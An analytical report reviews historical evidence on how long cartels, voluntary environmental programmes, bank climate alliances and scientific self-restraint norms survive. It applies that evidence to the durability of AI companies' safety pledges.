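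Levenstein and Suslow fitted separate proportional hazards models to "death by antitrust" and "natural death", treating cartels that ended the other way as censored. Natural death was meant to cover defection, dissension and entry, but more than half of the natural deaths were amnesty applications, in which a member confessed to the authorities in return for immunity or lower fines. They argue that this is a form of defection, because a firm will confess when the cartel is no longer profitable. For example, the French company Rhône-Poulenc reported a cartel in methionine, a feed additive, after a large producer outside the cartel had reduced its influence over prices to very little. Rhône-Poulenc did not report its cartel in methylglucamine, whose two members controlled the entire world market.

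The argument is reasonable, but a company that abandons a safety pledge receives no immunity. Excluding the amnesty cases, only 13 of the 81 cartels collapsed through cheating or market entry. The cartels were active for a combined 654 years, so the hazard of such a collapse was 2 per cent a year, compared with 12 per cent for endings of all kinds.

Both rates are too low, because the sample includes only cartels that were still active after 1990. It leaves out a cartel that ran from 1975 to 1985 but counts all the early years of one that began in 1975 and survived. The same problem affects the finding that the hazard of natural death was about four times higher after 1995, which Levenstein and Suslow attribute to tougher enforcement. No cartel in their sample could have ended in the 1970s or 1980s, so the measured hazard before 1995 is too low.

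### Average lives and early collapses

The 81 cartels lasted 8.1 years on average, with a median of 7. *Price-Fixing Hits Home* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2015) found a mean of 6.15 years and a median of 5 among 490 cartels prosecuted in the United States between 1961 and 2013. An average of five to eight years has been a rule of thumb for a century or more, according to *Cartel Detection and Duration Worldwide*.

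The 2006 survey reports a wider range of averages, from 3.7 to 10 years. The 10-year average comes from Japanese export cartels that the state actively supported. The 3.7-year average comes from Suslow's study of 71 international cartels between 1920 and 1939, and covers only the 28 that ended before the Second World War. Including those that the war cut off raises the average to 8.3 years, which is still a minimum. Dividing the 28 endings by the roughly 590 years of combined cartel activity gives a hazard of about 5 per cent a year and a half-life of almost 15 years. This may be the most relevant rate in the cartel literature for AI pledges, because these cartels mostly operated where the law neither enforced such agreements nor seriously threatened them. However, the rate is still based on firms that profited from restraint.

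Average durations also obscure two peaks in how long cartels last. Levenstein and Suslow found that many cartels break up within a year, many others last five to ten years, and a few last for decades. In their sample of 42 international cartels from the 1990s, many lasted only one year, about twice as many lasted four to six, and the longest lasted 23.

Early collapse is even more common in Brazil. *The Determinants of Cartel Duration in Brazil* (Burnier da Silveira, 2025) examines all 120 cartels that the country's competition authority had punished by the end of 2022. They lasted 4.1 years on average, but the median was one year, and about a fifth lasted less than three months. The Kaplan-Meier estimate of survival is 31 per cent after five years, 12 per cent after ten and 4 per cent after fifteen. The corresponding figures in an earlier study of 41 cartels punished by the European Commission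 were 60, 35 and 12 per cent.

The Brazilian figures imply that about half the cartels ended in their first year. The survivors then ended at a rate of about 12 per cent a year until year five, and about 20 per cent a year over the following decade. A cartel that survived its first year was thus much less likely to end in a given year than a new one, but there is no sign that this risk kept falling as the cartel aged.

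Some cartels recorded as lasting a few months may have run for years, with too little evidence for the authority to prove it. Recorded durations averaged 7.7 years when a member had confessed under the leniency programme and 2.8 years otherwise. Burnier da Silveira suggests that confessions come with better records, which let the authority prove a longer conspiracy.

### What held cartels together

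Levenstein and Suslow's estimates for the 81 international cartels often differ between the two kinds of death. The table gives the estimated effects as hazard ratios, where a ratio below 1 means a lower risk.

| Feature | Natural death | Death by antitrust |
|---|---|---|
| Scheme to compensate members that sold too little | 0.14 | not tested |
| Active role for a trade association | 0.22 | 2.52 |
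| Retaliation after perceived cheating | 4.11 | 0.39 |
| A member unable to cover its interest payments | 3.41 | not tested |
| Customers or territories assigned to members | 0.59 (not significant) | 0.23 |

A third of the cartels had a compensation scheme. In the vitamin A cartel, a producer that ended the year well over its sales quota had to buy vitamins from those that had sold too little. This removed much of the gain from overselling, and the members did not have to decide whether a producer had oversold by cheating or because demand had changed unexpectedly. Cartels with such a scheme had an 86 per cent lower hazard of natural death.

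Retaliation was less common, occurring in 19 per cent of the cartels, and was associated with a hazard four times as high. "Cartels that have to punish are not stable cartels," Levenstein and Suslow conclude. This is consistent with the repeated-game account, in which the threat of punishment keeps firms in line and a threat that works seldom has to be carried out. Nearly all the cartels relied on such a threat. Actual punishment often followed a dispute about the terms. When the Danish pipe maker Løgstør rejected the terms proposed by ABB, the industry leader, prices in major markets fell by 20 per cent, though the members went on meeting. Retaliation may therefore be more a symptom of a failing agreement than a cause.

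These estimates are imprecise because they rest on only about thirty natural deaths. The reported test statistics imply 95 per cent intervals of roughly 0.03 to 0.6 for compensation and 1.2 to 14 for retaliation. Levenstein and Suslow's coding also introduces a bias, because they counted a cartel as having a feature if it appeared at any point in the cartel's life. Long-lived cartels had more time to adopt a compensation scheme, which makes the schemes look more protective than they were. They also had more time to retaliate, so the harmful association with retaliation appeared despite this bias.

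In four-fifths of the cartels, members exchanged sales or price data to check on one another. Some cartels hired outsiders to collect the data, such as Fides, a Swiss firm that gathered production and sales reports from cardboard makers. Monitoring had no significant effect on natural death, but this is weak evidence that it was useless, because few cartels went without it and those few may have been in markets where cheating was easy to see. Comparisons of treaties with and without inspections have the same problem.

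The evidence fits the theory that impatient firms defect, but it is mixed on which signs of impatience predict a cartel's breakup. Among the international cartels, having a member that could not cover its interest payments more than tripled the hazard of breakup, while general interest rates made no difference. In the American data, Levenstein and Suslow found that cartels broke up more often when real interest rates were high, and that financial weakness had no significant effect. Most of the American firms were privately held, so the measure of weakness came from other companies in the same industry, which may explain why it did not predict breakups. The American data also cover a longer period, with larger swings in interest rates.

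New rivals ended more of the international cartels than cheating did. Chinese producers raised their share of the world market for vitamin B6 from 3 per cent in 1991 to 48 per cent in 1993, and by the first half of 1994 the cartel's members had decided to give up. More than a third of the cartels tried to keep outsiders out, for instance by buying them or refusing to license technology. Levenstein and Suslow write that this helped, but they estimate a hazard ratio of about 2, which would mean that cartels taking such steps were about twice as likely to end at any given time. The estimate is mostly not statistically significant, and cartels may have taken these steps when entry already threatened them.

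In the 2006 survey, entry and bargaining problems were the most frequent causes of cartel failure. Bargaining sometimes becomes easier as members gain experience, but entry becomes more likely over time as outsiders respond to high prices. If entry follows the same pattern in AI, a pledge among today's leading developers would become harder to sustain as others caught up, even if the signatories trusted one another more.

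### Cartels that nobody caught

Nearly all these figures, except those for the older legal cartels, describe conspiracies that the authorities discovered. Levenstein and Suslow suspected that their average was too high, because short-lived cartels may disappear before anyone notices them. Other economists thought such averages were too low, because discovery cuts a cartel's life short. Harrington and Wei (2017) showed in *What Can the Duration of Discovered Cartels Tell Us…?* that the bias can go in either direction.

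In this model, a cartel has one probability of collapsing each year and another of being discovered. If these probabilities are the same for every cartel, the discovered cartels are a representative sample. Differences between cartels bias the sample. For example, suppose there are two equally large groups, both with a 10 per cent chance of discovery each year, but one with a 50 per cent chance of collapse and the other with 5 per cent. The cartels last 4.4 years on average, but the discovered ones average 5.8, because fragile cartels usually collapse before anyone finds them. If every cartel instead has a 10 per cent chance of collapse, and the chance of discovery is 50 per cent in one group and 5 per cent in the other, the overall average is again 4.4 years. The discovered cartels now average only 3.2 years, because most of them are easy to find and discovery ends them early.

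Harrington and Wei applied the model to 224 discovered American cartels formed between 1960 and 1985, which had lasted 5.8 years on average. They concluded that this figure could be up to about 10 per cent too high or 15 per cent too low, which puts the average for all cartels between 5.3 and 6.8 years. Their best estimate is that 17 per cent of cartels end each year, so half would end in just under four years. The range depends on the distribution they assumed for the differences between cartels. It also does not account for dating errors, which probably make recorded lives too short because prosecutors often cannot prove when a cartel began.

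Several studies misread cartel lifetimes as showing that a cartel has around a 15 per cent chance of being caught each year. Under the model, lifetimes show only the combined rate at which cartels collapse or are discovered, so they also cannot show what share of cartels escapes detection. Most published opinions put the share that authorities uncover at between 10 and 33 per cent, according to *Cartel Detection and Duration Worldwide*.

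Changes in enforcement can also distort comparisons over time. *Evaluating Leniency with Missing Information on Undetected Cartels* (Zhou, 2011) found that the average life of discovered cartels rises soon after an effective leniency programme begins and falls later. The programme makes the weakest cartels collapse at once, which leaves longer-lived ones for the authorities to find. A rising average can therefore mean that cartels have become harder to sustain. Public AI pledges largely avoid this problem, because outsiders can list them when they are made and so include those that fail early.

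## Voluntary environmental and climate programmes

In a voluntary environmental programme, companies promise to pollute less than the law allows, or to manage and report their pollution in ways the law does not require. These promises resemble AI safety commitments more closely than price-fixing does, because companies make them in public, keeping them usually costs money, and the main reward is a better reputation. The record shows both how long companies stay in a programme and how long the programme itself lasts.

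Figures for both are available for the National Environmental Performance Track, which the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) ran from 2000 to 2009. Its members were individual facilities, from factories to post offices. They had to comply with environmental law, run an environmental management system and set goals beyond legal requirements. In return, the EPA praised them publicly, made them a low priority for routine inspections and relaxed some of their reporting duties.

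### How long members stay

Coglianese and Nash (2014), in *Performance Track's Postmortem*, give the number of facilities that joined and left each year.

| Year | Members at start | Removed or not renewed by the EPA | Left voluntarily | Share leaving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 227 | 1 | 0 | 0.4% |
| 2002 | 251 | 13 | 11 | 10% |
| 2003 | 282 | 15 | 18 | 12% |
| 2004 | 311 | 15 | 56 | 23% |
| 2005 | 298 | 7 | 14 | 7% |
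| 2006 | 370 | 8 | 14 | 6% |
| 2007 | 417 | 7 | 24 | 7% |
| 2008 | 538 | 16 | 17 | 6% |

The EPA admitted 783 facilities in all, and 236 had left by the end of 2008. Dividing the departures by roughly 2,850 facility-years of membership gives a hazard of about 8 per cent a year and a half-life of a little over eight years. But the hazard varied greatly over time. Membership ran for three years, so the founding members came up for renewal in 2004, and about a quarter of them did not reapply. Those that stayed would have faced renewal again around 2007, when there was no comparable wave of departures. The least committed founders had probably left at the first renewal, since they could do so simply by not reapplying.

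Some facilities left for reasons other than opposition to their commitments. Managers most often cited a closure, sale or reorganisation, although many also found the reporting burdensome or saw little value in membership. When the EPA removed a facility, it was usually for failing to file an annual report. The memberships were also less independent than they appear in the table, because five organisations, including Johnson & Johnson and the US Postal Service, held 142 of the final 547.

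*Join In... and Drop Out?* (2019) applied survival analysis to departures from one prominent voluntary environmental programme. More transparent firms stayed longer, and the study treats transparency as a way for firms to commit themselves. That is plausible, since a company that publishes its results is easier to catch backing away from its commitments. But companies with good results also have more reason to publish them, and they might have stayed anyway. The study also found that ratings of how well firms took part encouraged top performers in high-impact industries to stay. It remains unclear how ratings affect weaker performers, who may prefer to leave before anyone scores them. AI companies face the same choice between staying and leaving now that outsiders score their compliance.

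Evidence on management certificates covers many more companies but measures time less well. ISO 14001, the best-known environmental certificate, requires a company to have an externally audited system for managing its environmental effects. *Decertification from international management standards* (Podrecca, Sartor and Nassimbeni, 2025) reviewed 54 studies of companies that gave up ISO 14001 and similar certificates. Exits are common in other programmes too. B Corp, a certificate for social and environmental responsibility, has 9,500 active companies and 2,000 that have lost or given up the label. The UN Global Compact, a pledge on responsible business, has 25,000 participants and 16,000 former ones. These totals are not enough to calculate a hazard because they do not include how long each member stayed.

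The most commonly reported reason for giving up a certificate is the cost and paperwork of keeping it, which appears in 25 of the 54 studies. The second is a lack of commercial benefit, which appears in 23. The benefit can shrink over time, because a certificate distinguishes a company less once its competitors have it too, and long-standing customers may trust the company without it. Some companies also find that most of the practical improvement came in the first few years, but they still have to pay every year to stay certified.

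Companies that give up the certificate often keep part of the practice. Of the studies that followed companies afterwards, five describe companies that kept all their procedures, eight describe companies that kept some, and four describe companies that kept none (several studies appear in more than one group). Companies that kept some procedures tended to keep staff training and other routines useful in daily work, and to drop internal audits, detailed records and supplier monitoring. Without these, an outsider would find it harder to tell whether the remaining practice was any good.

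### Targets that disappear

Some companies neither keep a promise nor openly abandon it. *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes* summarises a study of 1,041 firms whose emissions targets fell due in 2020. Of these, 60.8 per cent met their targets and 8.5 per cent failed. The remaining 30.7 per cent stopped disclosing before 2021, so nobody could check from their disclosures whether they had succeeded.

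Leaving out the firms that disappeared puts the failure rate at 12 per cent. But the study estimates that 63.2 per cent of the disappeared firms with absolute targets, meaning a fixed cut in total emissions, would probably have failed. If the same share applied to all the firms that disappeared, the true failure rate would be about 28 per cent. That figure may be too high, since other kinds of target may be easier to meet, but it shows how many failures can go uncounted when companies choose when observation stops. Firms that failed openly also faced few consequences. The media covered only three of the 88 firms that missed their targets, and the 88 firms' share prices did not react significantly.

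A company may also stop reporting voluntarily because the law now requires it to report elsewhere. The targets study drew its data from CDP, a non-profit that has collected companies' environmental disclosures since 2001. Trellis' *Why CDP faces an uncertain future after 25 years of progress* (2026) reports that the number of companies disclosing to CDP fell in 2025 for the first time. More than 40 jurisdictions now require some form of emissions disclosure or soon will. Trellis also cites a University of Zurich study of over 3,400 companies in 36 countries, which found that a company's likelihood of disclosing to CDP fell by 5.5 per cent after disclosure became mandatory.

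The effect is small, so replacement by law explains only some of the departures. Other companies complain about fees, technical faults and scores. One transport company still submits its data but asks CDP not to score it, because some oil and gas companies have scored fairly well and nobody wants to rank below them.

### The closure of Performance Track

Performance Track began under President Clinton and continued under President Bush. On 16 March 2009, eight weeks after President Obama took office, the new EPA administrator, Lisa Jackson, announced that she was ending it. She wrote that the programme came from "a different era" and might not suit present challenges, and that members of Congress and others had asked her to act. The programme officially ended on 14 May.

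The decision ended 547 memberships at once, more than twice as many as had ended one by one over the previous eight years. A forecast based on how often facilities left would have missed the main risk to memberships. Members could still display their certificates as a record of past achievement, but they no longer had to file their reports for 2008, and the EPA withdrew the regulatory benefits in June.

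According to Coglianese and Nash, money was probably another reason. Environmental groups and some EPA staff thought that voluntary programmes took resources away from regulation. The groups had also opposed the EPA's plans for larger rewards because they doubted that members were doing enough to deserve them. Coglianese and Nash came to share this doubt, as they found no evidence that members were top environmental performers. Members differed from other facilities mainly in being more inclined to seek out community groups and government, and they also valued public recognition more. The programme therefore had few defenders who could cite measured results.

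Jackson's EPA announced the end of a second programme, Climate Leaders, in September 2010, after eight years. The agency pointed to new rules that required companies to report greenhouse gas emissions, and to climate programmes run by states and environmental groups. Legal requirements had thus partly replaced the voluntary programme. Performance Track had no such federal successor, but at least fifteen states were still running similar schemes when Coglianese and Nash wrote, and former members helped to set up a new organisation with state agencies.

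### The Net-Zero Banking Alliance

Unlike Performance Track, which ended while its membership was still growing, the Net-Zero Banking Alliance ended because its members left. Forty-three banks founded it in April 2021 with support from the UN Environment Programme. Members promised to bring the emissions financed by their loans and investments to net zero by 2050 and to set interim targets within 18 months of joining. The six largest American banks joined during 2021, and membership later passed 140.

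Political opposition in the United States began long before any of the six left. In October 2022 the attorneys general of 19 states demanded documents from them about their part in the alliance. Texas, which restricts state business with companies that "boycott" the energy industry, reviewed whether members could go on underwriting its public bonds. Republicans on the House Judiciary Committee accused a coalition of climate-minded investors of acting as a "climate cartel". The legal theory was that competitors who agree to finance less oil and coal are restraining trade, as firms do when they agree to restrict output. The alliance left lending decisions to each bank, but a bank would still have had to argue this in court.

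Donald Trump's election in November 2024 made it more likely that the federal government would adopt the same view. Later that month, Texas and ten other states sued three of the world's largest asset managers, alleging that they had conspired to reduce coal production. The first big American bank left the alliance nine days later.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 6 December 2024 | Goldman Sachs leaves |
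| 20 December 2024 | Wells Fargo leaves |
| 31 December 2024 | Citigroup and Bank of America leave |
| 2 January 2025 | Morgan Stanley leaves |
| 7 January 2025 | JPMorgan Chase leaves |
| January 2025 | Canada's largest banks begin to leave |
| March 2025 | Several of Japan's largest banks leave |
| April 2025 | Remaining members drop the requirement to align with a 1.5°C limit on warming |
| July and August 2025 | HSBC, Barclays and UBS leave |
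| 27 August 2025 | The alliance suspends its activities and asks members to vote on its future |
| 3 October 2025 | The alliance ceases operations |

The alliance lasted about four and a half years. It weakened its main requirement in April, but three of Europe's largest banks still left within the next four months.

Some of the banks' own promises outlasted their membership. Most departing banks said they would keep working towards their climate goals, and the alliance's guidance on setting targets stayed public. But Wells Fargo dropped its goal of net-zero financed emissions in February 2025, about ten weeks after it left. As a member, it could not have done so without breaking the alliance's rules.

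### Exits that trigger further exits

By early December 2024 the six American banks had about 20 bank-years of membership between them, and none had left. Assuming a constant hazard, that record is consistent with any departure rate up to about 15 per cent a year, at 95 per cent confidence. Even at that rate, each bank would have had little more than a 1 per cent chance of leaving in any given month. If the banks had decided independently, the chance of all six leaving within 32 days would have been far below one in a billion.

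The six American banks may have left together because the election and the threat of litigation affected them all at the same time, or because each departure made the next one easier. The first bank to leave attracts most of the criticism. As the alliance shrinks, the remaining members become more conspicuous targets for prosecutors and membership becomes less useful to them. The American departures alone are not enough to tell these explanations apart, but Barclays gave the second one when it left in August, saying that with most of the global banks gone, the alliance no longer had the membership to support the bank's plans.

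A sister alliance of insurers had already broken up in the same way. Munich Re left in March 2023, citing antitrust risk. Many of the other large members followed within about two months, and the alliance closed in April 2024. Here too the members shared a legal threat, so it is hard to say how many would have left if Munich Re had stayed.

Imitation seems to matter less in programmes that get less public attention, or at least researchers seldom report it. Only two of the 54 studies that Podrecca and colleagues reviewed list it as a reason for giving up a certificate. One factory's decision about ISO 14001 rarely makes the news, whereas bankers, journalists and state officials were all watching the alliance.

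Six linked departures therefore carry much less information about survival than six separate ones. Standard methods treat every ending as independent, so the intervals they give are too narrow. A long period without departures is also less reassuring than it looks, because a joint pledge by a handful of AI developers could hold for years and then lose most of its signatories in a month, particularly if a government came to see the pledge as collusion.

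### What the 33/50 programme left behind

The EPA's 33/50 programme is the best case for studying what companies do after a promise expires. It began in 1991 and asked companies to cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals from 1988 levels, by 33 per cent by the end of 1992 and by 50 per cent by the end of 1995, and then ended as planned. Nearly 1,300 companies took part. A company could join by writing a letter that promised to reduce any of the chemicals by any amount, and the EPA did not try to check whether individual companies kept their promises.

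McGuire, Hoang and Prakash (2017), in *How Voluntary Environmental Programs Reduce Pollution*, followed about 12,000 plants until 2013, eighteen years after the programme ended. They distinguished between producing less waste, which the EPA prefers, and dealing with waste afterwards by recycling it, burning it for energy or treating it so that it is destroyed or made stable. Treatment is the EPA's least preferred of these four methods.

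The table shows, in percentage points, how much a parent company's participation changed the probability that its plant used each method for the 17 chemicals.

| Method | 1991–95 | 1996–2004 | 2005–13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New steps to produce less waste | +9 | −5 | −4 (not significant) |
| Recycling | +13 | +8 | +20 |
| Burning for energy | +10 | +4 (not significant) | 0 (not significant) |
| Treatment | +35 | +31 | +24 |

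Recycling and treatment continued for almost two decades after the programme ended, and the pattern was similar for chemicals that 33/50 had never covered. McGuire and colleagues suggest that companies had already invested in equipment, staff and routines, and do not simply abandon these when an obligation ends. The preferred method, producing less waste, fared worse, since participants were no more likely than others to take new steps towards it after the programme ended.

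That decline may look worse than it was. Every year, plants report the weight of waste they recycle and treat, so a continuing practice keeps showing up in the data. But they report waste prevention as a count of the steps they take, so a plant that replaced a toxic solvent in 1993 might have avoided the waste for decades with nothing more to report. McGuire and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell how long such earlier steps kept working.

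The lasting gains may also be overstated. The EPA has no data on these practices from before 1991, so some participants may already have been treating more of their waste. To address this, the study compared plants whose parent companies were among the 600 the EPA invited first with plants whose parent companies were not. But the EPA chose those 600 for their high emissions, and large polluters may have more treatment equipment whether or not they join a programme. The study adjusts for each parent company's 1990 emissions, which reduces this problem but does not remove it. The use of a treatment method is also a poor measure of how much pollution a plant prevents. An earlier study by Xiang Bi and Madhu Khanna found no effect on emissions in the two years after 33/50 ended.

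### Stricter programmes

In *When Are Voluntary Environmental Programs More Effective?*, Flankova, Tashman and colleagues (2024) combined 103 studies of 23 programmes and rated each programme's governance quality, meaning how rigorous its internal rules and institutions are. Programmes with better governance did more to improve their participants' environmental and financial performance.

This meta-analysis measures effectiveness, so it does not show that members stay longer in well-governed programmes or that such programmes last longer. The financial result gives some reason to expect this, because a lack of commercial benefit is one of the main reasons companies give up certificates. But rigorous rules also cost more to follow, and the burden of maintaining a certificate is the most common reason for giving it up.

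Stricter programmes also tend to attract fewer companies. Coglianese and Nash compared Performance Track with two other EPA programmes. Companies could join the 33/50 programme by sending a letter, and nearly 1,300 did. Performance Track had a 29-page application and about 550 members at its largest. Project XL offered companies exemptions from regulation if they could show that this would improve their environmental performance, but each agreement needed long negotiations with officials and community groups. Intel's took 100 meetings of four to six hours each, and only about fifty companies and other regulated bodies took part fully. Larger rewards did not make up for the extra effort, because officials who offered more also demanded more, partly to protect themselves from accusations of favouring polluters.

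## Research moratoria and professional codes

In July 1974, eleven American biologists asked scientists worldwide to postpone certain experiments. There was no reward for complying or penalty for refusing, but as far as anyone knows, they all complied. The moratorium lasted seven months. Two other self-imposed professional norms, a limit on growing human embryos and a ban on advertising by doctors, lasted far longer, for different reasons.

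### The recombinant DNA moratorium

Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists have spliced together from different organisms. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was planning work that could have put genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Another biologist, Robert Pollack, telephoned to object, and Berg postponed the experiment. By 1973 a new enzyme had made such splicing easy. Biologists at a conference that June voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to look into the hazards, and the academy gave the task to Berg.

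In an open letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1974), Berg, Baltimore and nine colleagues asked scientists to defer two types of experiment: giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and linking DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself in bacteria. They asked only for careful thought before experiments that put other animal DNA into bacteria. Grace (2015) reports in *The Asilomar Conference*, a case study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, that the group kept the list short partly so that others would accept it.

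The moratorium was to last until scientists had better evaluated the hazards or found ways to stop the new molecules from spreading. This made it the reverse of an if-then commitment, because it applied immediately and would end once its condition was met. The letter also proposed an international meeting early the next year, which set a rough date for revisiting the question.

The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* calls the moratorium "universally observed", and Grace agrees. Some scientists gave up work they had already begun. Fredrickson's *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991) reports that Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist in Alabama, pledged to stop experiments of the first type already under way in his laboratory. But nobody inspected laboratories, so the evidence for full compliance is that no breach ever became known.

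That evidence is stronger here than it would be in many other fields, because scientists get credit for a discovery by publishing it first, and publishing a deferred experiment would have revealed the violation. Promises that were harder to check were kept less reliably. In the early 1970s the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of such research, agreed to share some hybrid viruses only with outside researchers who signed a memorandum on the hazards. Compliance was hard to check because published results seldom show how a laboratory handles a virus. Fredrickson notes that a number of the researchers failed to live up to the memorandum.

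Support for the moratorium was already weakening when it ended. James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure, had signed the letter but called for an end to the pause at a meeting in February 1975. Maxine Singer, one of the meeting's organisers, asked him what had changed in six months. Commercial pressure had barely begun. Stanford had applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, but no company was yet selling anything made with it. The astronomer Martin Rees, whom Grace cites, suspects that a voluntary consensus would be harder to reach today, because the field was small then and competition has since intensified.

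### From a pause to funders' rules

About 150 scientists attended the promised meeting at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. On the last evening, lawyers told them what could happen in court if their research harmed anyone. The next morning, 27 February 1975, they agreed overwhelmingly, by a show of hands, that work should proceed with safeguards and that "the pause is over". Only four or five, including Watson, voted against the organisers' provisional statement as a whole.

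The final version of the *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) replaced a ban on a few kinds of experiment with rules for all recombinant DNA experiments. It matched experiments to four levels of containment. The lowest required little more than laboratory coats and a ban on eating at the bench, and the highest required airlocks and showers. Scientists were still to defer some experiments, including those with toxin genes or with DNA from highly dangerous pathogens. The organisers expected protection to be strictest at the start and to change as evidence came in.

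An NIH committee adopted the statement the following day as interim rules for laboratories with federal support. These rules proved harder to sustain than the moratorium. Donald Fredrickson became director of the NIH later that year and issued full guidelines in June 1976. In *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*, Fredrickson wrote that by then the voluntary agreements "were losing their hold on the scientists". He did not say how many breaches there had been, and he had a reason to stress the urgency, since he was explaining why the NIH had not waited for an environmental review. If he was right, scientists who had kept a strict pause for seven months were drifting away from a more permissive agreement within sixteen months. Unlike the pause, which was simple and had an end in sight, the Asilomar rules were complicated, required facilities that many laboratories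 lacked, and had no end date.

The 1976 guidelines bound only researchers funded by the NIH, but they made up most of the field. Other federal agencies soon adopted the guidelines, and most companies followed them voluntarily. Scientists who ignored the guidelines could lose their grants. The Institute of Medicine's *Historical and Policy Timelines for Recombinant DNA Technology* (2014) records that an American investigator carried out the first human gene transfer experiments in Italy and Israel in 1980, and that the NIH later barred him from funding for misleading regulators. Legislators were also threatening stricter rules. Members of the 1977–78 Congress introduced twelve bills to regulate the research. None passed, though several states and local governments adopted their own rules.

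Johnson (1982), in *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*, a briefing for Congress, lists the steps by which the NIH then relaxed its rules.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| December 1978 | Revised guidelines take over, with a procedure for further changes |
| January 1980 | Lower containment for many experiments with *E. coli* K-12, the strain used in about 80 per cent of studies |
| November 1980 | Lower containment for experiments with other host cells |
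| July 1981 | Exemption for research with K-12 |
| April 1982 | Further revision, with the guidelines still mandatory for institutions that the NIH funds |

The NIH had good reasons for most of this. Specialists in infection, whom the molecular biologists had largely left out, concluded at a 1977 workshop that K-12 was very unlikely to become an epidemic pathogen, and none of the hazards debated at Asilomar has since appeared. If anything, the rules changed too slowly. Fredrickson thought they needed revision within six months, but the first revision took two and a half years because the original guidelines contained no procedure for it.

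The people who argued for relaxing the guidelines also stood to benefit from the change. In 1981 David Baltimore, who had signed the 1974 letter, and a colleague proposed turning the guidelines into a voluntary code with no penalties. The NIH's advisory committee, which had gained six members from outside biology at the end of 1978, voted 17 to 3 for an alternative that kept the guidelines mandatory. By 2015, according to Grace, the guidelines placed few constraints on recombinant DNA research. In 2018 NIH officials proposed removing the advisory committee's role from the guidelines.

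### The 14-day limit on human embryos

In 1979 an ethics board advising the US government recommended that researchers keep no human embryo alive in the laboratory for more than 14 days after fertilisation. A British committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock proposed the same limit in 1984. The primitive streak, the first sign of the body's axis, appears at about that age, and after that an embryo can no longer split into twins. The British Parliament wrote the limit into law in 1990, and by 2016 at least a dozen countries had a similar law. The United States has no federal law setting the limit, so scientists there relied on professional guidelines.

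For most of this time the limit did not constrain researchers, because they could seldom keep an embryo alive for much more than a week. The usual record was nine days. In 2016, teams in Cambridge and New York used better culture techniques to reach 12 to 13 days, and both stopped to stay within the limit. Calls to reconsider it appeared in the month the results were published. In May 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research, whose guidelines are the main international standard in the field, removed culture beyond the limit from its list of prohibited research. It set no new limit, but advised that special review committees could consider such work where the law allowed it and the public broadly supported it.

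As a professional norm, then, the limit lasted about 42 years, but for the first 37 of them hardly anyone could have broken it. Suppose that people who are able and tempted to break a norm appear at a rate $\lambda$, and that each of them does so with probability $p$. The hazard of a breach is then

$$h = \lambda p.$$

This can be low because people respect the norm, which makes $p$ small, or because nobody can break it yet, which makes $\lambda$ small. A long record without breaches does not distinguish between these explanations. If $k$ people have had the opportunity to break the norm, and they decide independently, the chance that none of them does is $(1-p)^k$. When $k$ is zero, this chance is 1 whatever the value of $p$, so the first 37 years provide almost no evidence about whether people respect the norm.

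The two teams of 2016 add very little evidence. With $k = 2$, any $p$ up to 78 per cent is consistent with the record at 95 per cent confidence. The Cambridge team also had a criminal law to consider, so only the New York team tested the voluntary norm, and one test cannot rule out any $p$ below 95 per cent. The recombinant DNA moratorium lasted only seven months, but it is better evidence because several groups were already planning the experiments. If ten laboratories could have gone ahead and none did, $p$ was probably below 26 per cent. The true bound is looser because the laboratories were watching one another, so their decisions were not independent. By the same reasoning, if an AI company has promised to pause at a level of capability that its models have not yet approached, the fact that it has not broken the promise is little evidence that it will keep it.

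Nobody is known to have broken the 14-day limit on embryo research. The profession relaxed the limit in its guidelines five years after it began to restrict research, so a count of breaches would not show how the norm weakened. One can defend the change as an ordinary review, since the scientific value of studying embryos beyond 14 days was hard to judge while nobody could do it. But researchers had accepted the limit when it ruled out nothing they could do, and they reconsidered it after it began to restrict their work.

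The laws have changed more slowly than the guidelines. France wrote a 14-day limit into its bioethics law in August 2021, three months after the stem-cell society had relaxed its own limit. The French law is heading for another update, and *Embryo research and stem cells in France* (Willows, 2026) discusses what this could mean for embryo research. Dutch and British advisers have recommended 28 days. In December 2026 the Nuffield Council on Bioethics (2026), an independent British body, found a strong case for a maximum of 30 days under strict conditions. The British limit remains 14 days unless Parliament changes it. Critics doubt that any new limit would hold once researchers could grow embryos for that long. *Time Limits for Experimenting on Human Embryos to Be Extended* (Smith, 2026) asks what would stop researchers from experimenting on fetuses once these can develop outside the body.

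Scientists can now study similar questions without an embryo, by coaxing stem cells into clusters that behave for several days much like an embryo settling into the womb. *The Embryo Nobody Conceived, and the Law That Never Saw It Coming* (McKay, 2026) points out that no American law determines when such a model counts as an embryo. A limit on embryo research can therefore stay in force while the work it was meant to restrain moves to models it does not clearly cover.

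### The ban on medical advertising

The American Medical Association (AMA) banned advertising in its first code of ethics, in 1847, calling public advertisements "derogatory to the dignity of the profession". Patients could not easily judge medical claims, and sellers of quack remedies advertised heavily. The ban also protected established doctors from newcomers who might have competed on price. Any doctor with enough money for a newspaper advertisement could have broken it.

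Besides relying on respect, medical societies could discipline or expel a member who advertised, and that doctor could then lose referrals from colleagues. The ban lasted for more than a century despite the constant temptation to advertise, but because doctors faced punishment for breaking it, its duration doesn't show how many would have followed it voluntarily.

Competition law ended the American Medical Association's (AMA) ban on advertising by doctors. In 1975 the Supreme Court held, in a case about lawyers' fees, that the learned professions were not exempt from antitrust law. That December the Federal Trade Commission accused the AMA and two Connecticut medical societies of restraining trade. In 1979 it ordered the AMA to stop restricting advertising, except for false or deceptive claims. An appeals court upheld most of the order in 1980, and the Supreme Court split four to four in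 1982, which left the upheld order in force.

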